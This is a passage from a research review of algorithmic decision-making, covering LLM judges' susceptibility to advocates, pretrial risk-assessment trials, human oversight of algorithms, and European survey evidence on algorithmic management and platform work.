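Both of Posner and Saran's experiments gave the decision-maker a neatly prepared case file. In the car-accident case, another judge had already established the facts before falling ill, and lawyers for both sides had made their arguments and cited the relevant law. A real trial judge would first have to decide whether to believe Parker about her pain, perhaps after watching her answer hostile questions. A manager deciding whether to sack someone often has no agreed facts at all. GPT-5's result is good evidence that it can apply known law to settled facts, which would be useful in many small disputes, but it is very little evidence of how well it can judge witnesses.

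Tests on real case files have also had less favourable results, at least for older models. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with a federal appeals court on whether a legal text was ambiguous, and they disagreed in four of the eight cases. The sample is tiny, the model is several generations old, and it may not have been wrong every time it disagreed with the court.

Nobody can simply mark a model's decisions in hard cases as right or wrong, so Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether those decisions depend on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals that had split real judges in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judges. Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so it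 could win much more than half the time only if its arguments swayed the judge.

The stronger advocate won most of the time before every model judge, averaging between 58% and 71% of cases depending on the model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of cases before one judge and over 90% before another. Courts should want advocacy to have some influence, given Fuller's right to be heard. But a worker with a weak lawyer has reason to worry about a judge that sides with the better advocate nine times in ten.

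A low score isn't necessarily a good sign either. When the strongest advocates faced the weakest, the judge least affected was GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting, one of the smallest models in the test. Suttle and Lillis warn that such a model may be unaffected because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one, rather than because its assessment of the case is firm. No human judges took this test, so it's unclear whether a good barrister would have had less influence on them.

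## Field studies of officials who decide with algorithmic advice

Most courts that use risk assessments leave the final decision to a judge, so a good prediction helps only if it changes what the judge does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on how well the scores predict, whether they predict better than judges, and how seeing a score changes judges' decisions. They conclude that the scores' effects on bail and sentencing have so far been modest at most.

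### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, which scientists built with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain that it uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender. Points for these facts add up to two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool also gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

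The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. A defendant who scores 4 for risk of new crime might be recommended for release in one county and for cash bail in another. Which county is right depends on a value judgement about how many people it is worth detaining to prevent one crime.

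Pretrial tools' predictions are better than chance but far from certain. Given two randomly chosen defendants, one who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tools rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise.

A score also estimates only what a defendant will do if released, which Imai and colleagues consider a basic flaw. Two men might have the same score because each has a 40% chance of missing court. Cash bail would help with the first, who would turn up if he had $500 at stake. It wouldn't help with the second, who can't pay and would lose his job during a month in jail without becoming any more reliable.

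### What detained people would have done

In a simulation published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City bail cases and estimated that following it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court.

Such estimates depend on what detained people would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical records, and a judge releases eighty, of whom eight miss court. Suppose also that the judge detained the other twenty because they had told the police they were leaving the state, and that fifteen of them would have missed court if released. A model that uses only the records would release all hundred. A simulation that assumes the detained defendants would miss court at the same rate as the released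 ones would then predict ten missed court dates instead of twenty-three.

Kleinberg and colleagues needed to estimate what detained people would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released many people of the kind that strict judges detained, so the researchers could base their estimates on how those released people behaved. Even the most lenient judges detained some people, though, and the researchers had to try different assumptions about what those people would have done.

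The simulation is now mainly of historical interest because it estimated what would happen if a court followed a sophisticated model, whereas most judges see simpler scores and may ignore them. Its findings about judges remain more useful. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. Another model, trained only to imitate the judges, prevented more crime than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

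The decision trees that Manchanda and colleagues fitted to the rulings of Texas magistrates also suggest that much of judging bail is routine. Trees with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. But the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree predicted, so a tree that matches 85% of the rest matches about 70% of all the decisions. The magistrates also refused a personal bond (release without paying) in 82.5% of cases, so a rule of always refusing would match most decisions too. The researchers therefore also reported a measure that gives refusals and releases equal weight.

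In a typical case, the magistrate already decides on a handful of facts, such as age and earlier warrants, so using a formula instead would remove less deliberation than people might imagine. It would also end the differences between magistrates, some of which look hard to defend. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most useful predictors of their decisions, though this doesn't prove that race itself swayed them.

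The serious loss would be the person who notices when the record is wrong or incomplete, as it was in every unpredictable case the researchers checked. A formula using the same data can't identify those cases.

### Two randomised trials

The best way to find out what a score does to decisions is to show it to judges in some cases and hide it in others. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. Imai and colleagues ran a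 similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The published counts imply these results:

| Share of cases | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge releases without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge agrees with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

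In both places, seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points, but the effect on defendants depended on how harsh the judges already were. In Dane County, judges who saw the score set cash bail for some people they would otherwise have released and released others they would otherwise have given cash bail, and these changes cancelled out. The Utah judges were far harsher than the tool. When it recommended release, they set cash bail about 80% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% if they could. The overall release rate there rose by about five percentage points, much more than chance would produce in a trial this large.

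The judge's decision in these trials doesn't always determine whether someone is jailed, because some people pay cash bail and leave, while others are held for another reason after the judge releases them. The Utah judges decided without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal history they looked up, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could add anything.

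Random assignment makes it possible to compare judges' errors with and without the score, even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without bail. Suppose that in two groups of equal size, 600 people go free and stay out of trouble when the score is hidden, and 620 do when it is shown. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge must therefore have set unnecessary bail for about twenty fewer of them when the score was shown, however many such people there were in total.

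Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score made no significant difference to errors, either overall or among either white or non-white arrestees. That doesn't rule out a small benefit. Because the same judge decided cases with and without the score, habits learned from the scores may have carried over to cases without them and hidden some of their effect.

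Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that automatically following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge, especially for non-white arrestees. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model now several generations old, it too was harsher than the judge.

The tool recommended bail in over a third of cases, while the judge set it in a quarter, and anyone who sets bail more often will usually set it unnecessarily more often. The judge's lower rate of unnecessary bail therefore doesn't show that the judge predicts better than the tool. A more lenient rulebook using the same scores might have closed much of the gap.

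Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues calculate that the case for showing judges the score gets stronger as the harm of cash bail increases relative to the harm of a new crime.

### Studies without randomisation

Experimental trials are rare, so most of the evidence comes from comparing courts before and after they adopted a risk assessment tool, or comparing courts that adopted one with courts that didn't. *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 such studies. The tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). For a court that used to jail 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean jailing about 30%, a bigger change than either trial found.

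However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. A county that introduces a score may also be trying to reduce its jail population in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison counts the effects of those efforts as effects of the score. The modest results of the trials are more reliable.

The evidence on race has similar weaknesses. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson et al., 2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but found few good studies. An average across many places can also hide how judges in one place use a tool.

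### Automation bias and selective override

How often judges agree with a risk assessment tool is a poor test of whether they simply accept its score, as critics often fear. The Dane County judge agreed with the tool in about three-quarters of cases when shown its score, but also in 70% of cases when not shown it.

Still, a recommendation seems to influence decisions apart from the information in the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the tool advised release.

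McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse the same pressure in a theoretical model. A judge may treat the recommendation as the default and hesitate to overrule a high-risk score, even when other facts suggest that the defendant is safe to release. The judge may have checked the case carefully and followed the advice as a precaution, so this isn't quite automation bias, and training judges to check more carefully would do little to reduce it.

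Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, judges at first changed their sentences in response to a risk assessment but later relied on it less, according to an analysis described in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). This is reassuring about judges, who have legal training and a tradition of independence, but less so about other officials, because research suggests that automation bias depends partly on workload. A benefits referee with five minutes per case may defer to software far more than a judge does.

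The better-documented problem in courts is *selective override*, in which officials follow the advice for some kinds of people and disregard it for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a pretrial tool in Kentucky that was supposed to reform bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so the tool increased racial disparities in release without increasing releases overall. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this, because the disparity came from how judges chose when to follow them.

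Selective overrides can also protect people, as they did in Virginia. Judges there gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score, but they were more lenient with young defendants than the scores implied. Because the tool counted youth as a risk factor, following it strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences. According to the simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, it would also have reduced incarceration overall, with slightly more reoffending. Removing the judges' discretion would have eliminated the racial disparity, the leniency toward young defendants and an obstacle to what the legislature wanted.

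### Green's case against human oversight

The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk assessments in sentencing, reasoning that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that such policies rely on officials to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which they often can't do. Requiring them to oversee it can then make a bad system look legitimate, which lets an agency adopt it without fixing its flaws.

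This second worry is plausible because participants in experiments readily approved of even a brief review. If the agency can also blame the official for whatever goes wrong, it has little reason to find out whether the review works. Green therefore proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on Green's first point. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a tool recommends detaining the roughly 16% of defendants who receive the highest score for new crime. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

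Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many offences or missed court dates would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Counting offences alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so see more of them offend. Matching release rates also removes the difference in harshness that complicates the comparison between judge and tool in Dane County. To estimate what detained people would have done if released, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had.

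On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In this city, at least, most judges used their discretion badly, which supports Green, although they overrode the algorithm too often rather than too rarely.

But the remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar records. Their use of information that the algorithm didn't have seems to have set them apart. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain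 low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The study included only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people, and their habits are only tentative evidence of what works. A court also couldn't easily identify them from their CVs, because their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

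The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who listen to both sides before deciding. A proper hearing is one of the few ways to get the kind of information that the best judges used well, so the results weaken the case for casual overrides more than the case for Fuller's right to be heard.

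Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits everyone. A court might let its best judges override the algorithm freely, teach the others what to look for, and restrict those who don't improve. That would be awkward in practice, since judges tend to guard their independence and a defendant could reasonably object to being assigned a judge with fewer powers. It would be easier for an employer, which can limit a manager's discretion at any time. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires.

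### When review adds more errors than it removes

A law can require a person to review every automated decision, but the review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 70, but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45. The total is now 115 errors, or 11.5%, compared with 10% for the system alone.

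A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and leaves 95% of correct decisions alone does more harm than good here, because there are nine correct decisions for every wrong one. In every 100 decisions, such a reviewer would correct an average of 3 errors and introduce 4.5 new ones.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The final error rate is

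*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

which is lower than *e* only if

*c* > *f*(1 − *e*) / *e*

In the example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 45%, of the system's errors. Alternatively, a reviewer who still caught only 30% would have to overturn fewer than 3.3% of the correct decisions. The required catch rate rises quickly as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overturns 5% of correct decisions | Catch rate needed if the reviewer overturns 1% |
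|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | Impossible | 49% |

A reviewer who was valuable when an agency bought its first system may do harm after an upgrade, even if they are just as careful as before. The agency could ask the reviewer to intervene only for a specific reason, such as a wrong date or a charge missing from the database.

In other words, review reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions that the reviewer overturns were wrong. In the example, the reviewer overturns 75 decisions and is right about 30 of them, or 40%. An agency could therefore learn a lot by having experts re-examine a sample of overturned decisions, although it would also need to check some of the decisions that the reviewer left alone to find out how many errors the reviewer misses.

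Some errors do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of benefits, and the reviewer gets 30 eligible people their money but wrongly pays 45 others. The review is still worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone does more than one and a half times as much harm as wrongly paying someone, which is easy to believe when the claimant has no other income. If the decisions are instead recommendations to release defendants, the same reviewer detains 30 people who would have offended and 45 who wouldn't have. Someone who thinks it worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one should prefer the system without the reviewer.

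## Surveys of the public, employers and workers

A government might reasonably ask the public how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, because the answer depends on people's values. But much of the polling on AI is far less specific. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The largest group, about 39%, dealt with AI in general, and only 18 studies dealt with automated decision-making.

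Where researchers did ask about particular uses, people tended to support AI that adds to what humans can do, as in medical diagnosis. They were warier of AI that replaced someone's judgement or threatened people's rights, as it would seem to do in most decisions about bail or dismissal.

Approval rates can also hide objections. In a small British survey that Biały and colleagues describe, 69% of 172 people accepted using AI to allocate donated livers, yet almost 62% agreed that AI would dehumanise healthcare, so at least three in ten held both views. The more strongly people expected dehumanisation, the less acceptable they found the policy, and this expectation was the strongest predictor of acceptance.

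People's opinions of an imagined AI manager may also differ from their experience of a real one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study whose survey respondents strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, a view that didn't match people's actual experience. But in five other experiments, some with live instructions and feedback from a manager based on the language model GPT-3, participants reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. Governments can use polls to find out whether a policy would be popular, but workers already managed by the software are a better source on what it's like.

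### How common algorithmic management is

The most detailed European figures come from AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did eight things that managers usually do:

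| What the system does automatically | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates shifts or rotas | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that the worker must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts if a worker's rating is too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate work | 4% |

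Software that allocates shifts is nearly five times as common as software that sets the pace. Use also varies widely between countries. In Poland, 40% of workers said a system allocated their tasks, compared with 7% in Greece.

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, also ran a survey in 2024. According to its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. AIM-WORK's figure for tasks is close to Eurofound's, but its figure for working hours is more than twice as high.

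Eurofound's exclusion of the self-employed can't explain the gap, because the AIM-WORK figure for employees alone is also 24%. The difference in wording probably matters more. AIM-WORK asked whether a digital device automatically allocated people's shifts to them, and a nurse whose manager writes the rota and sends it through an app might say yes. Eurofound asked whether a program did the task, and *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts everyone who said it did so to a large extent or to some extent. Eurofound's figure is much lower even with that broad definition, so 24% is probably too high an estimate of how many workers have their hours decided by software. Workers can also underreport the use of software, since they may never learn that it produced the rota their manager reads out.

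Estimates of total exposure vary even more. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) estimates that 42.3% of workers are exposed to algorithmic management and that the share could reach 55.5% in the medium term. A figure that high presumably includes anyone who experiences at least one of several practices.

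AIM-WORK produces very different estimates of how common workplace monitoring and algorithmic management are, depending on how they are defined. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues sorted sixteen practices into four kinds: physical monitoring (such as cameras and GPS), monitoring of computer activity, algorithmic direction (such as rotas and instructions), and algorithmic evaluation (such as rankings and points). Their results imply that about 71% of workers experience at least one practice, but only 2% experience all four kinds. They warn that a very broad definition puts a firm that only records working hours in the same category as one that monitors, directs and evaluates its staff.

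### What managers doubt

Surveys of employers add another complication because they usually count firms rather than workers. Suppose ten firms employ a hundred people each, and eight of them use software to schedule a quarter of their staff. Then 80% of the firms use the software, but it schedules only 20% of the workers.

The OECD surveyed over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about their use of algorithmic management tools. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports that these tools are already common in most of these countries. Managers said the tools often improved their decisions and their job satisfaction.

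That is weak evidence that the decisions improved, because the managers were rating themselves. A manager who no longer spends Sunday evening on the rota may be happier and sincerely think the new rota is better, while the staff disagree.

The managers' doubts are more informative, since people have less reason to exaggerate the faults of tools they use. The managers mentioned unclear accountability, difficulty following the tools' logic, and inadequate protection of workers' health. The first two problems make each other worse. A supervisor who can't follow how the software scored a worker can't explain the score to her or tell whether it's wrong. If nobody has decided who is responsible for the score, the worker may go from the supervisor to the personnel department to the software company without finding anyone who can change it. She has then lost any effective way to contest the score,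 and her supervisor may have little more power over it than she does.

### Autonomy, breaks and stress

For AIM-WORK, interviewers asked workers about stress, about their autonomy over the order, pace and content of their tasks, and about whether they could take a break if necessary. They also asked, in a separate question, about choosing their hours. The questions on tasks, breaks and hours together come close to work autonomy as defined earlier, but the answers reflect how workers see their jobs. For example, someone who has only worked on a production line may consider a little freedom to be a lot.

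In July, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the survey for the first comparison across EU countries of how individual practices relate to a broad range of working conditions. Overall, workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more work-related stress. Practices that direct the work itself, particularly how and how fast people carry out tasks, were most strongly linked to less discretion and more intense work. But the relationships varied in size and even direction depending on the practice, and some software was associated with conditions that were no worse, or better.

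The practices most strongly linked to lost autonomy are among the rarer ones. Only 10% of workers get automatic instructions, and 5% have software that sets their speed. A union with limited bargaining time should probably prioritise pace-setting over automated rotas, even though rotas affect far more of its members.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani also found that exposure to several practices tends to make the outcomes worse. Averages published by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues indicate the rough scale. Workers under physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, but neither of the other two kinds, had almost exactly average autonomy. Those who also had algorithmic evaluation were 0.12 standard deviations below average, and those with all four kinds were 0.27 below.

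These averages don't allow for the different jobs people do. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues therefore also compared workers after adjusting for country, sector, broad occupation, age, sex, income, time in the job, union representation, firm size and country of birth. In the table, each number is the difference, in standard deviations, from workers who use digital tools but face little or no monitoring or algorithmic management:

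| Workers | Autonomy, unadjusted | Autonomy, adjusted | Stress, unadjusted | Stress, adjusted | Income, unadjusted | Income, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | −0.32 | −0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| Physical monitoring and direction | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Activity monitoring and evaluation | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| No digital tools at all | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.11 |

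In the income columns, workers under all four kinds of software earn half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but the difference disappears after adjusting for country, occupation and other characteristics. These workers earn less because of the jobs they have and the places they live. Without the adjustment, the gap would look like strong evidence that the software pushes down wages.

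The autonomy gap for the same workers hardly changes, which makes it the most convincing negative result in the survey. The gap isn't huge, though. If autonomy scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen worker under all four kinds would have more autonomy than a randomly chosen worker from the comparison group about four times in ten. The full model also explains only about 3% of the variation in autonomy, so most of the difference in autonomy between jobs comes from other factors.

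Office workers fare much better. Those subject to activity monitoring and algorithmic evaluation have less choice over their hours, but the adjusted differences in autonomy and stress are small enough to be due to chance. A clerk may dislike software that logs her emails and ranks her on a dashboard, but workers with such software don't seem, on average, to have much less control over their tasks.

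Monitoring may cause some of the harm that people attribute to algorithmic direction. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) studied ten forms of monitoring and found that workers tracked by cameras, wearable sensors or GPS had less autonomy, more intense work and less flexible hours, whether or not their workplace also used algorithmic management. If the tracking itself is responsible, a warehouse that switched off its automated instructions but kept its wearable sensors would restore only part of what workers had lost.

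Performance monitoring also stood out in Eurofound's results, where it had the most consistent links with poorer health and well-being of the three practices studied. Employees who had both monitoring and *job strain* (demands that exceed the resources they have to meet them) reported more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family than either factor alone would predict. Automated task allocation had the weakest link with strain. This doesn't contradict the July analysis, because Eurofound's three practices don't include setting the pace or giving step-by-step instructions, and exhaustion isn't the same as a lack of discretion. Eurofound did find that employees under algorithmic management were more likely to say that technology set their pace.

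### A train driver and a van driver

None of this shows that the software caused the losses. For example, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues mention locomotive drivers as an occupation with a high level of algorithmic direction, but train drivers have never chosen their own route, and timetables fixed their departure times long before scheduling software existed.

Suppose a railway's drivers rate their autonomy at 2 out of 10, and their rating stays at 2 after the railway installs software that issues their rotas and instructions. A small firm's van drivers, who plan their own rounds and have no such software, rate theirs at 6. A survey taken then would show drivers under algorithmic management reporting four points less autonomy, even though the software had not reduced it.

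Adjusting for occupation and sector might not remove the difference, because AIM-WORK's adjustment uses broad groups in which both kinds of driver count as machine operators in the transport sector. A researcher would need to follow the same drivers from before they got the software, ideally alongside similar drivers who never got it.

One result in the survey hints that this problem is real. Many jobs are tightly constrained without any software, and after adjustment, workers who use no digital tools have less autonomy than those whom software both tracks and directs.

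The bias could also run the other way. Before smartphones, employers could hardly supervise van drivers who were out all day, so the drivers had a lot of freedom and employers had a strong reason to install tracking. If employers mostly introduced software in jobs like these, it could have removed much of the workers' freedom and still left them with an average amount, so a single survey would show no loss. This is plausible because workers whose only digital tools are mobile devices report an average of 1.6 of the eight algorithmic management practices, compared with about 1 for workers overall.

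### Why the country and the workplace matter

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), another AIM-WORK paper, finds the negative associations with job quality almost exclusively in Central and Eastern European member states. In Western countries, job quality was generally no worse for workers under the same kinds of monitoring and management.

The EU average therefore makes the software look more harmful than it seems to be in the West, and probably less harmful than it is in the East. It may also reflect the East more than the West, since workers under all four kinds of control are most common in the East, at 5% to 10% in many countries there.

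The paper argues that labour market institutions explain the contrast. Evidence from Germany gives this some support. Physical monitoring and algorithmic direction tend to go together in manufacturing, yet the combination is less common in Germany than one would expect from its large manufacturing sector. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite case studies in which German works councils, elected to represent a firm's staff, limited what employers could install.

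But East and West differ in many ways besides their institutions. A Polish warehouse may run the same software as a German one but with higher targets, fewer staff or more temporary contracts, and the survey's eight yes-or-no questions wouldn't detect these differences. The institutional explanation is plausible, but so far it rests mainly on comparisons with this problem.

Comparing workplaces within a country avoids some of this difficulty. For *Computer in command*, Jensen and Nørgaard (2024) surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland on behalf of a centre-left European think tank, with support from Nordic unions. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. These workers reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. Among Swedish warehouse workers,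 those under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and trust.

The choice of sectors probably explains much of why Jensen and Nørgaard found harm in four Northern countries when the AIM-WORK paper found so little in the West. They studied jobs where this kind of software is used intensively, whereas a national sample includes many people whose only contact with it is an automated rota. For the same reason, 76% shouldn't be read as the share of all Nordic workers.

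Their most useful result is that algorithmic management wasn't associated with lower job satisfaction, autonomy or trust where employees had a lot of say and management decisions were transparent. Nørgaard adds that sufficiently intense surveillance harms the working environment even then. Many workplaces also don't meet these conditions. Under half of the Finnish workers were happy with what their employer told them or thought they had a say in how it used algorithms.

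A company that consults its staff about software is probably a better employer in other ways too, so consultation may not fully explain the result. The same people also rated both their influence and their autonomy, and someone fed up with her boss might rate both lower. The result still makes sense, because warehouse pickers who help set up a system can point out that one aisle is always blocked on Mondays, and a target that allows for this leaves them more room to decide how to work.

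In AIM-WORK, algorithmic management was slightly more common in workplaces with a union than in those without one, even after adjustment. Unions don't seem to keep the software out, so how much influence they have over its design and use probably matters more than whether a workplace has one.

### Workers on online platforms

Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, another EU agency, surveyed almost 4,000 people in 15 member states who work remotely through online platforms, including programmers, teachers and people who do very small tasks for pay. About 78% said that the platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications, and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) sorts the workers into four regimes:

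| Regime | Share of respondents | What the worker experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Heavy monitoring, rankings and points, little choice of tasks, and penalties for poor performance |
| Gamified assignment | Almost a third | Moderate monitoring, strong pressure from rankings and points, and little choice of tasks |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Free choice of tasks, but heavy monitoring while doing them |
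| Low control | 14% | Little monitoring or ranking, free choice of tasks, and few penalties |

More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control and just 10% were under low control, although people often assume that software can closely control only simple, repetitive work. Eurofound suggests that platforms achieve this control by breaking professional services into specific tasks. A programmer who has until three o'clock to fix a single bug, while software takes screenshots of her work, makes far fewer decisions about what to build and how than one whom a firm employs for years.

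Skill seems to protect workers more in ordinary jobs. In AIM-WORK, professionals were among the workers least likely to experience algorithmic direction. The programmer may have the same qualifications in both settings, so the difference probably depends more on how she gets her work and how easily the client can replace her.

Age made a bigger difference than sex or education. Among workers aged 50 to 65, 38% reported screen monitoring, compared with 57% of those under 35. Eurofound thinks older workers may choose less controlling platforms, relying on their experience and reputation to find work there. If so, the software has less control over people who can leave, as one would expect from the republican argument about domination.

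Penalties for poor performance also vary. About a third of respondents faced none, and over 40% would get a warning first. But depending on the group, between 20% and 27% said their platform would immediately end their work or suspend their account if they fell below its standards. These workers could lose access to the platform even if they had chosen every task themselves.

These results describe a small part of the labour market. Eurofound puts platform work of all kinds at 2–5% of EU employment. In AIM-WORK, 2.7% of respondents had earned something from a platform in the past year, and it was the main job for only about a fifth of them, or roughly one in 200 respondents overall.

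Gig work looks far more common in New York, where more than one in five people do it, according to Swaner's *Surveilled and Directed* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, since "gig jobs" can include casual work that no app controls. Swaner also found widespread concern among gig workers about how apps direct and control their work. One would expect such concern if the platforms dominate drivers, but it doesn't measure how much control the apps take from them.

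## Interviews and observation in warehouses and app-based work

Surveys link software that directs and paces work with lower autonomy, but questionnaires rarely show how workers lose control. In an interview, a worker can describe what the app showed her, what she did next, what happened as a result and how she felt about it. Interviews are good evidence of how a system narrows people's choices and what that means to them, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a study may include only sixteen people, all volunteers.

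### Offers and ratings

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed earlier research and described six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions. They evaluate workers by recording and rating them, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. The scheme of direction, evaluation and discipline comes from the economist Richard Edwards, who published it in 1979.

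Employers had much of this control before software, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from earlier methods partly because they can record more, respond instantly and work in ways that workers can't see. A driver may have no idea why a trip went to someone else, whereas a factory worker can at least see how fast the belt is moving.

Hidden information can make a choice nearly worthless. In research that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, Uber drivers couldn't see a passenger's destination before accepting the ride. Suppose a driver has fifteen seconds to accept a $12 trip. If it ends in the city centre, she will soon find another passenger, but if it ends in a distant village, she will drive back empty. She can refuse the trip, but she doesn't know which trips are worth refusing. Platforms could also deactivate drivers who accepted too few rides. These examples date from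 the 2010s and the apps may have changed since, but any app that hides what a job involves would have a similar effect.

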